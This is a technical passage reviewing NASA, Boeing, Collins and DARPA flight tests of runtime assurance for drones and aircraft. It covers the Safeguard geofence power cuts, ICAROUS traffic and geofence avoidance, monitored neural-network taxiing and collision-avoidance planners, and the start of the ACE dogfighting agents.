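A 2015 prototype flew on several multirotors with different autopilots. Dill and colleagues report that the flights included avoidance manoeuvres and terminations, but don't say how many of each there were.

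Young and colleagues later reported three kinds of test with an octocopter:

- In the first, the drone repeatedly crossed the edge of a rectangular region while Safeguard only recorded its outputs. The team found no false alarms or missed detections, but they don't report how many times the drone crossed.
- In the second, the drone flew along a road at 8 m/s towards a no-fly zone over a junction. Safeguard's warning made it stop and back away. It tried again twice, more slowly, and each time got closer before the warning.
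- In the third, the team simulated an autopilot failure in which the drone ignored the warning. At the terminate boundary, Safeguard triggered an automatic landing, which kept the drone out of the zone.

In the third test, the team used a landing instead of a power cut to avoid wrecking the drone. A landing needs working flight controls, so the test was weaker evidence that Safeguard could handle a real autopilot failure than a power cut would have been.

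### Two real power cuts

NASA planned a contest called SAND, in which drones from small companies would search a simulated disaster area with Safeguard aboard. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes 48 preparatory flights totalling four hours. The drones could search a 50 by 50 m area at speeds up to 5 m/s and heights up to 30 m without triggering a flight termination.

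The team tested Safeguard's connection to an explosive wire cutter in stages. On six flights, the termination signal only switched on a light. On two more, it fired the cutter on a wire that was not part of the drone's power supply. The team then attached the cutter to the motors' power cable.

The flight of the first drone, a Tarot X6, tested Safeguard against a real malfunction. The drone was supposed to search the area and then fly towards the southwest boundary. When the operator switched to automatic flight, it surged upwards, and the autopilot began an emergency landing without holding its position. The wind pushed the drone towards the western boundary, which the team had not planned to approach. The safety pilot was trying to regain control when Safeguard cut the power, and the drone came down inside the boundary.

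The second drone, a DJI S1000, flew towards the boundary as planned. Safeguard cut the power, and the drone fell into a net the team had put out. NASA reported that the drone was damaged but might be repairable.

| | Tarot X6 | DJI S1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Height at the power cut | 39 m | 28.5 m |
| Ground speed | 4.2 m/s | 4.9 m/s |
| Wind | 8 knots | 6 knots |
| Distance travelled while falling | About 18 m | About 15 m |
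| Excess over the drag-free estimate | 6.1 m | 3.1 m |

Both drones were moving roughly with the wind, which carried them further, and their slowing propellers still produced some lift. The drag-free estimate is therefore not a safe upper limit on how far they could travel while falling, even though air resistance might be expected to shorten that distance.

Safeguard's calculation included an allowance for sudden acceleration just before the power cut. The team had tried to make this allowance cover wind too. With the settings used that day, the fall formula gives about 15 m for the Tarot, which is 3 m too short, and about 18 m for the DJI, which is 3 m too long. The Tarot still stayed inside the boundary. Safeguard's full calculation also allows for navigation error.

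Geuther and colleagues decided to add a fixed 10 m buffer for wind instead. They estimated that a drone at a height of 30 m, flying near the contest's maximum speed in a 15-knot wind, would travel 21 m horizontally as it fell. The flight area at the original contest site was only about 27 m from the boundary at its closest. The team had extrapolated the estimate from two falls in much lighter winds, and they recommended more flight tests. NASA postponed the contest.

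### The cost of a wrong trigger

In the SAND configuration, Safeguard cut the power if the drone neared the boundary or exceeded its altitude limit, if either of two GPS sources failed, or if the two disagreed too much. The GPS triggers make sense for containment, because a drone that has lost its position might be anywhere. But a faulty receiver could also bring down a drone flying safely in the middle of its area, and jamming could disable both sources at once.

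If Safeguard triggers falsely over an empty field, the operator loses a drone, but over a street the falling drone could injure someone. Safeguard does not check for people below before it cuts the power. The two test drones reached 16 to 17 m/s as they fell, about the speed of a brick dropped from 14 m. Four hours of flight is far too little to measure how often rare false triggers would happen.

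A parachute would soften the impact, but the drone would drift farther before landing. From 60 m, a drone descending at 5 m/s takes 12 seconds to land, and a wind of 4 m/s would carry it 48 m in that time. The terminate boundary would have to allow for this drift.

Larger margins also reduce the usable airspace. Safeguard applies its distance limit whichever way the drone is heading, so in the 60 m example, the drone could not fly at 15 m/s anywhere over a field 140 m wide. The operator would have to fly lower or more slowly, or find a larger field.

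### Choosing a gentler response

Langley's next system used Safeguard as one of several monitors and could make the drone hover or land instead of cutting its power. Ancel, Moore and colleagues reported on its flights in 2024 in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*. The drone was a modified Tarot T18 octocopter. Its primary controller was again a conventional autopilot, and the monitoring software ran on separate computers.

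| Hazard | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Less than 50 feet away | Hover |
| Lost pilot radio link | Signal below a minimum | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
| Poor satellite navigation | Reception or accuracy at failure level | Land immediately |
| Geofence | A fall after total power loss would cross the boundary | Land immediately |
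| Possible loss of control | Depends on the risk to people below | Continue, fly to an assigned landing point or land immediately |

For the last hazard, the software estimated once a second where the drone would hit the ground if it went out of control. It calculated the probability of a casualty from the number of people there, their shelter and the energy of the impact. It then weighed this against the likelihood of losing control, which it estimated from the autopilot, the motors and the wind.

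If several alarms occurred together, landing immediately took priority over flying to a landing point, which took priority over hovering. Another monitor, developed with formal methods tools, checked that the autopilot could carry out the chosen command. The team tested these checks in the laboratory before the flights, and the monitor never had to reject a command in the air.

Neogi, Young and Dill explained in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* how the system handled Safeguard's two signals. An early warning made the drone hold its position while the pilot decided what to do, and an urgent alert made it land. Before the flights, the team tested 92 distinct failure cases using flight logs and a simulator. They fixed the design errors they found and reran all the cases.

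On 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the system only recorded what it would have done. It could command the autopilot on another 54 flights, up to October 2023. The drone flew over an empty test range with virtual buildings and crowds, and the pilot took over after each intervention to fly it past the hazard.

One flight included two hovers, one diversion to a landing point and one immediate landing, which the pilot interrupted within seconds. The immediate landing began when the drone was between two virtual buildings and over a dense virtual crowd. The obstacle and crowd alarms had both gone off, and the system correctly chose the higher-priority response, which was to land immediately. This meant descending towards the people the system was meant to protect. A controlled descent is safer than a fall, but the priority order did not ensure that the ground below was clear.

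On another flight, a real drop in the radio signal triggered the autopilot's own emergency return before the new system reacted to a nearby virtual building. The battery monitor later signaled for an immediate landing. The pilot stopped the drone, and the ground operator confirmed that the battery was low. The pilot then flew it manually towards the launch point and used the autopilot to land it.

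Ancel and colleagues reported that the autopilot responded almost at once and as expected in nearly all cases. The team tested the response to a loss of control by giving the software a constant high wind speed, which raised the estimated likelihood of losing control. They did not damage the motors or the autopilot to cause a real one.

The gentler responses depend on the autopilot to fly the hover or the landing, and it may be unable to do either if it fails. Ancel and colleagues wrote that a complete system would need an independent, highly trusted controller for this case. Safeguard's wire cutter works without the autopilot, but it can only make the drone fall.

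## ICAROUS, NASA's onboard safety software for drones, 2016 to 2023

ICAROUS (Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations of Unmanned Systems), also from NASA's Langley Research Center, is meant to let a drone continue its flight, whereas Safeguard ends it. If a small drone is about to cross a geofence or come too close to another aircraft, ICAROUS takes control, steers the drone clear and resumes the mission, all without a pilot's command. According to NASA's *A Brief Introduction*, the software is meant to let drones fly beyond the pilot's sight without constant human supervision.

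The Langley team presented the first version in 2016. In January 2018, they released a second version, which split the software into separate applications (NASA, *Releases*, 2018).

The primary controller is the drone's ordinary autopilot following a list of waypoints, sometimes with extra software for a task such as tracking an object. ICAROUS supplies the monitors and computes the escape manoeuvre, but the same autopilot has to fly it. Unlike Safeguard, ICAROUS therefore cannot help if the autopilot fails.

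### Separate applications on a shared bus

Small autopilots have little computing power to spare, so ICAROUS runs on a companion computer, a second computer aboard the drone. Its applications exchange messages through the core Flight System, which grew out of spacecraft software from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Each application publishes its results on a software bus, and any other application can subscribe to them. An interface application sends commands to the autopilot in MAVLink, a message format that many drone autopilots accept. To use a different autopilot, engineers only have to write a new interface application.

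NASA's *ICAROUS Modules* lists the main parts, which differ in how thoroughly the team has verified them:

| Part | Job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitor | Predicts a loss of well clear and finds safe headings, using DAIDALUS | Proofs of the algorithms |
| Geofence monitor | Predicts a boundary crossing and suggests a recovery point, using PolyCARP | Proofs of the algorithms |
| Trajectory manager | Plans routes around geofences and traffic | Simulation and flight tests |
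| Cognition | Decides which problem to deal with and how | Tests, and a formal check of a small part |
| Guidance | Turns the decision into flight commands | Tests, and a simplified version in the same formal check |

### From an intruder to the return

Consiglio, Duffy and colleagues (2019), in *Sense and Avoid Characterization of the Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations*, described a head-on encounter between an octocopter carrying ICAROUS, flying at 10 m/s, and a fixed-wing drone flying at 20 m/s. On their planned paths the two would pass 500 feet apart. Suppose that the settings require 1,000 feet and an alert 20 seconds before the drones get closer than that:

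1. The fixed-wing drone broadcasts its position and velocity once a second over ADS-B, a system that many piloted aircraft also use. A receiver on the octocopter passes the messages to ICAROUS.
2. When the drones are about 880 m apart, the traffic monitor predicts a loss of well clear in 20 seconds.
3. Cognition takes control and ignores commands from the mission software.
4. ICAROUS chooses a heading that avoids the conflict, and the autopilot turns the octocopter. In these tests ICAROUS could only change the heading, not the speed or altitude.
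5. ICAROUS keeps checking whether the conflict is over, and whether a turn towards the next waypoint would cause a new one.
6. When both checks allow it, the octocopter turns towards the next waypoint and the mission resumes.

The octocopter turns at 10 degrees per second, so it needs about 19 seconds to turn sideways and add the missing 500 feet. The two drones would have passed each other 29 seconds after the alert, which leaves about 10 seconds to spare. The second check in step 5 makes this a latched design, which prevents the octocopter from turning back into the same conflict.

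### When the escape leads across a geofence

A heading that avoids another aircraft may take the drone out of its permitted area. Suppose a drone is flying at 10 m/s, parallel to a geofence 80 m to its right, and the nearest heading that avoids the other aircraft is 40 degrees to the right. On that heading, the drone moves sideways at 6.4 m/s and reaches the geofence in about 12 seconds. If the other aircraft takes 20 seconds to pass, the drone crosses the geofence while avoiding it.

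In *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operation of Unmanned Systems with Distributed Onboard*, Balachandran, Muñoz and colleagues use the term tactical resolution for a simple turn that prevents one conflict without accounting for others. Each monitor's warning therefore includes details such as the severity, the time left and the point of no return. Cognition uses these to sort the warnings and select which part of the software calculates a response. It can have the trajectory manager calculate a route that avoids both the fence and the intruder, assuming that the intruder keeps a constant velocity.

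In a later version, Cognition has a "handler" for each situation. Each handler has a trigger and a priority, and only the triggered handler with the highest priority runs. EVAA also gives control to one response at a time, but it chooses by comparing the consequences of denying control to each monitor. When two hazards occur together, ICAROUS resolves both only if the chosen handler's route takes both into account. The proofs of DAIDALUS and PolyCARP do not establish that such a route exists or that the planner will find it in time.

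### Faults in the decision logic

Humphrey and Muñoz (2024), in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, examined Cognition with a model checker, a program that searches every possible behaviour of a simplified model for any that break a rule. Their model covered take-off, following the flight plan and landing, but not traffic or geofences.

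Even this small part contained mistakes. After take-off, Cognition never recorded that the drone was in flight, so the flight-plan handler did not start. The developers had worked around this with extra code that started the handler directly. When Humphrey and Muñoz corrected the fault in their model, the handler restarted repeatedly. After fixing that, they found that the landing handler interrupted the flight-plan handler, whose shutdown step then did not run. This last fault could affect avoidance, because ICAROUS interrupts the current handler whenever one with a higher priority takes over.

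An experimental version of the software with these corrections passed 43 of 44 integration tests. The failed test involved the traffic monitor, which was not in the model. Humphrey and Muñoz had modelled the simulation version, whose parts run one after another. The parts run in parallel in the version for real drones, and timing differences occasionally make integration tests fail.

### Early flights and the ISAAC test

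In an early flight at Langley, a drone flew beyond visual line of sight through an urban environment. The team had marked two road junctions as no-fly zones and placed the waypoints so that the flight plan crossed them. ICAROUS routed the drone around both. In another demonstration, it kept a drone away from an intruder drone parked on the ground. The required horizontal separation was only 12 m. The drones exchanged positions by radio. When intruders were moving, the team flew them at a different altitude for safety. Balachandran and colleagues presented these flights as illustrations, so the results don't show how reliably ICAROUS works.

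The ISAAC test (ICAROUS Sense and Avoid Characterization) measured separation over many encounters near Smithfield, Virginia. Consiglio and colleagues first simulated required separations from 300 to 2,000 feet and alert times up to 25 seconds. They then flew the octocopter against a Tempest fixed-wing drone and a piloted Cirrus SR22, neither of which tried to avoid it. These encounters were head-on and at right angles, with required separations of 1,000 and 2,000 feet.

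| | Tempest drone | Cirrus SR22 |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's speed | 20 m/s | About 51 m/s |
| Closing speed, head-on | 30 m/s | About 60 m/s |
| Successful test runs | 16 | 26 |
| Runs that lost the required separation | 0 | 16 |

Consiglio and colleagues attributed 15 of the 16 losses to the test site and the settings. The operators had to keep the drone in sight, so some encounters with the faster Cirrus began too close to the required separation, or already inside it. These runs are therefore weak evidence of how ICAROUS would perform with enough warning. The shortfalls ranged from 14 to 1,000 feet.

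The octocopter needed early warning because it was slow. In the tests with a 2,000-foot separation requirement, the Cirrus's path was offset by 1,000 feet, so the octocopter had to move another 1,000 feet away. At 10 m/s that takes about 30 seconds, and the Cirrus covers 1.6 km in that time. The best setting combined the 2,000-foot requirement with an alert 20 seconds before the predicted loss of separation. Consiglio and colleagues flew only five encounters with this setting and judged it effective in all of them.

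In the remaining case, the octocopter unexpectedly slowed to about 0.5 m/s, possibly because of an autopilot problem. The traffic monitor first calculated a response 21 seconds before the closest approach. It found changes of speed and altitude that would keep the aircraft far enough apart, but Cognition could not yet use them, and no change of heading would have been enough. The monitor found the first usable heading five seconds later, and the Cirrus passed 759 feet away.

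The ADS-B receiver picked up more than 90% of the Tempest's messages when the Tempest transmitted at full power, and more than 95% of the Cirrus's. The team then reduced the Tempest's transmission power from 40 watts to 0.4 watts, because thousands of drones transmitting at full power could overload the frequency. The receiver still picked up 83% of the messages at distances up to 1,200 m, which was enough for avoidance.

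Strong vibration was a bigger problem, as it coincided with gaps of up to 10 seconds. Two drones closing at 30 m/s get 300 m closer in that time, almost all of a 1,000-foot separation. All the flights took place in mild wind. ICAROUS could not have detected an intruder that broadcast nothing. Some runs had a geofence on one side of the octocopter's path to make it turn the other way, but Consiglio and colleagues do not report those results separately.

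### The High Density Vertiplex flights

Between February and April 2022, NASA's High Density Vertiplex project flew 30-pound drones as stand-ins for air taxis around a vertiport, a landing site for such aircraft. *High Density Vertiplex Flight Test Report* (Mcswain, 2023) analysed six avoidance runs with complete data. In each, one drone was approaching to land when a second made a simulated emergency landing at the same vertiport or a separate site nearby. ICAROUS, running on the first drone, was set to keep the two 500 feet apart horizontally unless they were at least 100 feet apart vertically.

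| Run in April 2022 | Emergency landing site | Distance when ICAROUS took control | Closest horizontal approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April, run 2 | Same vertiport | 620 ft | 407 ft |
| 12 April, run 3 | Separate site | 690 ft | 447 ft |
| 21 April, run 2 | Same vertiport | 760 ft | 519 ft |
| 21 April, run 4 | Separate site | 620 ft | 487 ft |
| 26 April, run 3 | Separate site | 770 ft | 488 ft |
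| 26 April, run 4 | Same vertiport | 940 ft | 471 ft |

The closest approach was under 500 feet in five of the six runs. Mcswain calculated the distances from the autopilots' satellite-navigation data, while ICAROUS used a separate receiver. Measurement error may therefore explain a difference of 12 or 13 feet, but it is less likely to explain the 93-foot shortfall on 5 April.

Mcswain linked the losses of well clear to gaps in the traffic data, and found that the team had implemented part of ICAROUS incorrectly. On 5 April, ICAROUS apparently treated each gap as clear airspace. It turned the drone back towards the landing approach, then away again when the other drone's position reappeared. Mcswain recommended a buffer for the space a drone needs to turn, and a geofence around a large test facility near the vertiport so that avoidance manoeuvres would not lead towards it.

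In the run with a 487-foot closest approach, the emergency drone reached its landing site, but its autopilot did not receive the landing command. The drone then began flying back to its launch point, towards the first drone. ICAROUS responded to this unplanned encounter with a second, larger turn.

In normal runs the team switched off the emergency drone's position broadcast once it began its final descent, because ICAROUS would otherwise have kept avoiding it and prevented the first drone from landing. Routine operations would need another solution, because a landing aircraft should not disappear from other aircraft's traffic data.

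The team flew two geofence runs on 30 March. On its own, the autopilot responded to a geofence by returning to the launch point, whereas ICAROUS was supposed to fly around the boundary and continue the mission. In the first run, ICAROUS turned right when the crew expected a left turn, so they aborted. In the second, it initially turned southeast, then followed the boundary and rejoined the flight plan. The team had unknowingly created a difficult case by placing the geofence close to another boundary and a sharp turn in the route. The problem had not appeared in simulation because the simulator used smooth navigation data and a simplified model of the drone's motion.

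### Later use and maintenance

In NASA's plan for later flights beyond visual line of sight, ICAROUS was a backup in case the crew failed to act, not the main protection (Coldsnow, Glaab and colleagues, 2023, *Safety Case for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*). A separate device could also cut off commands from ICAROUS and the other experimental software, much as Sikorsky's system did with EVAA.

In May and June 2023, the project made 81 flights with up to five drones in the air at once. All the drones carried ICAROUS, which operators could switch on or off (Schaefer, Petty and colleagues, 2024, *High Density Vertiplex*). The flights mainly tested vertiport scheduling and the people managing it. The flight test lead stopped one run after an operator noticed a diversion order too late and two drones turned towards the same point.

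The latest ICAROUS release NASA lists is version 2.2.6, from 3 January 2022. Humphrey and Muñoz reported in 2024 that NASA was using ICAROUS in simulations for Air Mobility Pathfinders, a project on air taxi operations. They planned to extend their formal model to the traffic monitor and the version for real drones.

### What a learned controller would change

In all these tests ICAROUS supervised conventional mission software, never a neural network. It could override a neural network in much the same way if the network only sent waypoints to the autopilot. But if the network controlled the motors directly, the drone would need a separate, trusted autopilot to fly the escape manoeuvre.

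The escape would also have to work after any abrupt turn by the network, whereas the ISAAC encounters were designed to begin in steady flight. Suppose a drone is flying at 10 m/s, parallel to a geofence 30 m away. A straight-line prediction shows no violation, but if the network turns the drone towards the fence at 10 degrees per second, the drone crosses it in about six seconds. The monitor would have to detect the turn early enough to reverse it, or ICAROUS would have to limit how sharply the network could turn the drone near a boundary.

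The return to the mission would also need a different check. ICAROUS checks whether the drone can safely head for the next waypoint, because the autopilot will steer it there. A network might do something else as soon as it regained control, such as turn back towards the intruder. Tests would therefore have to include controllers designed to steer towards traffic and geofences, and would have to start from sharp turns and include gaps in the position data like those on 5 April.

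## Neural networks flown under runtime assurance, 2018 to 2023

Boeing and the avionics company Collins Aerospace put trained neural networks inside an explicit runtime assurance design as part of Assured Autonomy, a DARPA research programme. One network steered an aircraft along a runway using camera images, and the other planned routes around approaching aircraft.

### Steering by camera

Boeing's taxiing network, TaxiNet, uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline. A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) reports that the network has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. Each image is 360 by 200 pixels with three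 colour values per pixel, which gives the network 216,000 input numbers.

Boeing required the system to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). A wrong position estimate can take the aircraft outside this limit even if the controller works perfectly. If the network estimates that the aircraft is 2 m left of the centreline when it is actually on it, the controller steers it 2 m to the right.

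Cofer, who led the Collins work, described four monitors. Three of them estimate the aircraft's position without the network:

| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Adds up the measured velocity over time | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When satellite navigation is unavailable or less accurate, and to correct its position |
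| Inertial | Adds up the measured acceleration over time | When neither of the others is available |
| Confidence | Checks whether the network's input resembles its training data | To help the aircraft resume after a temporary slowdown or stop |

The inertial monitor comes last because its errors grow quickly. A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² puts the position estimate off by 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 2 m after 20.

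A selector picks the position monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then issues one of three commands (normal, slow or halt) based on the aircraft's present position and where it would stop if it braked.

Suppose the aircraft is taxiing at 10 m/s, 1 m to the right of the centreline and pointing 3 degrees to the right of it. If it brakes at 1.5 m/s², it needs 33 m to stop and drifts another 1.7 m sideways, ending 2.7 m from the centreline. At 5 m/s, it would stop in about 8 m, 1.4 m from the centreline.

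The backup slows the aircraft, and the network keeps steering. This gives the network more time to correct its estimate while the monitors' uncertainty falls. The designers wanted to avoid stopping unnecessarily on a runway.

### Proofs for the decision logic

The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that the programs met those specifications. Copilot, by contrast, generates monitors. The position monitors in the taxiing system used traditional algorithms that engineers could verify separately.

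Another tool, AGREE, checked the contracts between components. A contract states what a component guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. For example, the contingency manager might guarantee that the aircraft will stop in time if the position error is no larger than the monitor reports. If the monitor reports an error of 0.5 m when the true error is 2 m, the proof is still valid, but the aircraft may leave the runway.

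### Networks trained at the wrong time of day

To test the monitors, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One learned only from morning images and then had to steer at 4 p.m., and another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. Cofer reported that the monitoring system intervened in both cases to keep the aircraft safe. In the noon test, it slowed or halted the aircraft based on the predicted cross-track error.

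It is unclear whether a real aircraft made these runs. DARPA (2020) announced that Collins, the University of California, Berkeley, and SGT, working with Boeing, had improved safety "on an aircraft during ground operations", but Cofer does not specify in the slides whether the defective networks ran on that aircraft or in a simulator. Collins Aerospace describes a demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform with a "simulated defect", which could mean a deliberately bad network on a real aircraft. Cofer also does not report the number of runs or the distances from the centreline, so the tests show that the monitors could catch a badly trained network but not how reliably.

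The position monitors can respond to a deviation without identifying the defect that caused it. They would respond the same way if the cause were a worn runway marking or a dirty lens, as long as their own measurements remained good.

A later study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), modelled a monitor inside the network that checks rules while the network processes an image. If the check fails a set number of times in a row, the aircraft aborts the taxi run. Requiring several failures makes needless stops rarer. If the check wrongly rejects 5% of images at random, three given images in a row all fail only once in 8,000 cases. However, it also delays the response to a real fault. The researchers used a mathematical model, without an aircraft, to calculate the probabilities of leaving the centreline and of aborting.

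### A network that plans around traffic

Boeing trained its collision-avoidance network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes about a million simulated encounters, equivalent to three years of flying. The network had to steer around one other aircraft, the intruder, and return to its original route. The intruder never reacted, and the network always received the intruder's exact position and speed.

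The training simulator was two-dimensional, and its turns were deliberately limited to 3 degrees per second. The real aircraft, a single-engine Cessna 208 Caravan, could turn at 5 degrees per second, so it should be able to fly any route that worked in the simulator.

Connecting the network's output directly to the aircraft's controller caused oscillations. Boeing instead used the network to produce a complete route:

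1. The software gives the network the positions, speeds and headings, and the network returns a command.
2. The software applies the command in the simple simulator, which gives the next state.
3. After 20 such steps, it records the aircraft's position as a waypoint.
4. It repeats this until it has 19 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, and adds one from the original route.
5. The existing autopilot flies the route.

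The calculation takes less than 60 milliseconds and covers 400 seconds of flight. The network is the primary controller for the route but cannot move a control surface.

In more than 10,000 simulated encounters with random starting conditions, the network avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98% of the time. Most failures occurred in encounters that began with the aircraft too close together. Osipychev and colleagues concluded that the failure rate was too high for the network to work without a safety layer.

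Some of these encounters may have been impossible to resolve. For example, if two aircraft approach head-on at 60 m/s each, a 25-degree turn begun when they are 10,000 m apart is enough to maintain 2,000 m of separation, the distance Boeing used in training. From 4,000 m, even a continuous turn at 3 degrees per second lets the distance fall to about 1,560 m, and no backup with the same speed and turning limit could keep the aircraft farther apart.

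### Two plans for each encounter

Boeing demonstrated the system with a Caravan at Grant County International Airport in Washington state in 2021. A second aircraft played the intruder. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, showed how the parts worked together:

1. The intruder broadcasts its position over ADS-B, and a detect-and-avoid function raises an alert.
2. The network and a separate backup planner each produce an avoidance route.
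3. Collins's software predicts the intruder's path and the Caravan's path along each route.
4. It assesses whether each route would keep the aircraft well clear of each other.
5. A selector chooses one of the two routes, and the aircraft's flight software carries it out.

Because the network proposes several minutes of flight at once, the monitor has to check the path between waypoints as well as the waypoints. Two aircraft closing at 120 m/s cover 2,400 m between one waypoint and the next, so they could be far enough apart at both waypoints but too close in between.

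A route that was safe when chosen can become unsafe, for example if the intruder turns. Osipychev and colleagues proposed a second check, made during the flight, that would compare the aircraft's actual path with the predicted one. If the difference grew too large, the monitor would request a new route or switch to the backup.

Cofer listed four kinds of test: ordinary encounters from various directions, a moving weather cell, a deliberately defective network, and replanning to extend the period that the monitor could assess. The slides describe the design in detail but don't show which of these tests took place in flight, how many runs there were, or how often the selector chose the backup route and why. They also include no measure of how well the design worked.

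In Cofer's diagram, the intruder's position comes only from ADS-B, so an error in that position would reach the network, the backup and the monitor alike. The taxiing system was better protected against this kind of shared error because its monitors used different sensors.

### Searching for defects with Marabou

Researchers from Collins and Boeing also analysed a collision-avoidance network mathematically with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. An engineer specifies a range of inputs and an unwanted output. Marabou searches the range for an input that produces that output and returns any it finds as a counterexample. If no such input exists, the network is free of that fault throughout the range.

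The network had eight inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and controlled only the direction of flight. Each hidden neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero, which allows up to 2¹²⁸ combinations. The network's calculation is linear within each combination, so Marabou can rule out large groups of combinations without trying every input.

The researchers first looked at aircraft exactly 2,000 m apart, where the next move could break the required separation. If both fly at speed v, the distance between them changes at the rate

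v × [cos(β − ψ) − cos(β − τ)]

Here β is the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's nose, ψ is the intruder's heading minus the aircraft's, and τ is the angle the aircraft turns in one second. Angles to the right are positive.

Suppose the intruder is directly to the right (β = 90°), both aircraft fly at 60 m/s, and the intruder points 2 degrees towards the aircraft (ψ = −2°):

| Aircraft's turn in one second | Change in distance |
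|---|---|
| None | −2.1 m/s |
| 2 degrees left | 0 |
| 3 degrees left | +1.0 m/s |

The network should therefore turn left by at least 2 degrees. If the intruder pointed more than 3 degrees towards the aircraft, no permitted turn could stop the distance from shrinking in that second, so the researchers looked only for violations that the network could have prevented. They found such violations for every intruder direction they sampled between 0 and 180 degrees.

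These violations are small at first, as in the example, and don't mean the aircraft would collide. But the network was supposed to maintain the separation, and the researchers suspected that its training had rarely included these conditions.

They then tested six kinds of encounter, including head-on approaches, overtaking and an intruder approaching from the right. The network met expectations in only one. Cofer reported that it always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. But it did not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance.

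A single counterexample is enough to fail an encounter type, so this result is compatible with a 98% success rate in random simulations. Those simulations may rarely include the conditions in which Marabou finds counterexamples.

The team also checked whether small input errors could reverse the direction of a turn. At one of five chosen points, changing the inputs by at most 0.02 switched the network from a strong left turn to a right turn. For an angle scaled from ±180 degrees to ±1, 0.02 is 3.6 degrees. Sensor noise could make an aircraft alternate between left and right turns.

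The researchers described the analysed network as flight-tested. But Osipychev and colleagues describe a network with 256 neurons in each hidden layer and some different inputs, and Boeing had trained several versions, so the counterexamples may not apply to every network that Boeing demonstrated.

### Defects that nobody has found

Engineers can use Marabou's counterexamples to repair the network, either by adding them to the training data with the correct turn or by starting new training encounters from them. They have to repeat the analysis after retraining. The analysis covers only the properties they specify, and it checks individual moments instead of a whole flight.

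Like VISTA's safety trips, the runtime monitor works without information about the defect. If the network's planned route leads straight at an oncoming aircraft, the monitor can predict a loss of separation and reject the route. The deliberately defective network directly tested this ability.

In *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer described the flight demonstration as using runtime assurance to guarantee that there would be no unintended behaviour. The guarantee can cover only the separation between aircraft, which is what the monitor checks, so the network can still produce unexpected routes.

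The two methods also suit different networks. In 2023 Cofer thought that simple networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could meet even the highest level of software assurance, if engineers could rule out unintended behaviour. Networks that process images, such as TaxiNet, were still too complex, and monitors that measure the aircraft's position independently are a more practical protection for them. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) later addressed a learned system at that highest level.

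## AI pilots in the X-62A during Air Combat Evolution, 2020 to 2024

DARPA started Air Combat Evolution (ACE) in 2019 to increase pilots' trust in combat AI, and chose dogfighting as the programme's test problem. Boeing's collision-avoidance network planned several minutes of flight at once, so other software could check the route before the aircraft followed it. Dogfighting aircraft can't plan that far ahead because they keep reacting to each other at close range. ACE's agents flew the X-62A, formerly VISTA, and the aircraft's existing safety trips and a safety pilot protected it from their mistakes.

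### Learning to dogfight in simulation

DARPA first held a competition, the AlphaDogfight Trials, to find out whether an AI could learn close combat at all. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator, which DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Eight teams entered agents that flew a simulated F-16. In the early rounds, in November 2019 and January 2020, they fought opponents supplied by APL. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed. APL trained the best one by self-play:

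1. The newest version of the agent fights earlier versions of itself, which the software keeps in a library.
2. The software picks skilled opponents more often, but includes weaker ones so that the agent doesn't learn to beat only one style of flying.
3. When the agent wins often enough, the software adds a copy of it to the library and makes the task harder.
4. The next version starts training.

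The simulator ran faster than real time. *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI's account of its work on the X-62A, reports that the company's agents completed millions of simulated dogfights a day.

What an agent learns depends on what earns it a reward. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain the scoring and how Lockheed Martin trained the agent that came second. An agent did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone extending from the agent's nose. At a distance of d feet, the rate was

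damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

An agent did damage five times as fast from 500 feet away as from 2,500 feet. It lost if its aircraft took too much damage or flew below an altitude of 1,000 feet.

An untrained agent rarely points its nose at the opponent for long enough to score, so it has little to learn from. The Lockheed team added smaller rewards based on expert knowledge. They trained three networks for different situations and a fourth to choose which one should fly. DeMay and colleagues warned that such rewards can encourage unintended behaviour.

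Johns Hopkins APL reported that on 20 August 2020 an agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. Lockheed's agent also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

The simulator gave the agents the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, an advantage they would not have in a real fight. They could also use tactics that would be unacceptable in a real aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Ryan Hefron, ACE's programme manager during the live flights, said the early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. The team added such rules before those flights.

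### Why ACE skipped the small aircraft

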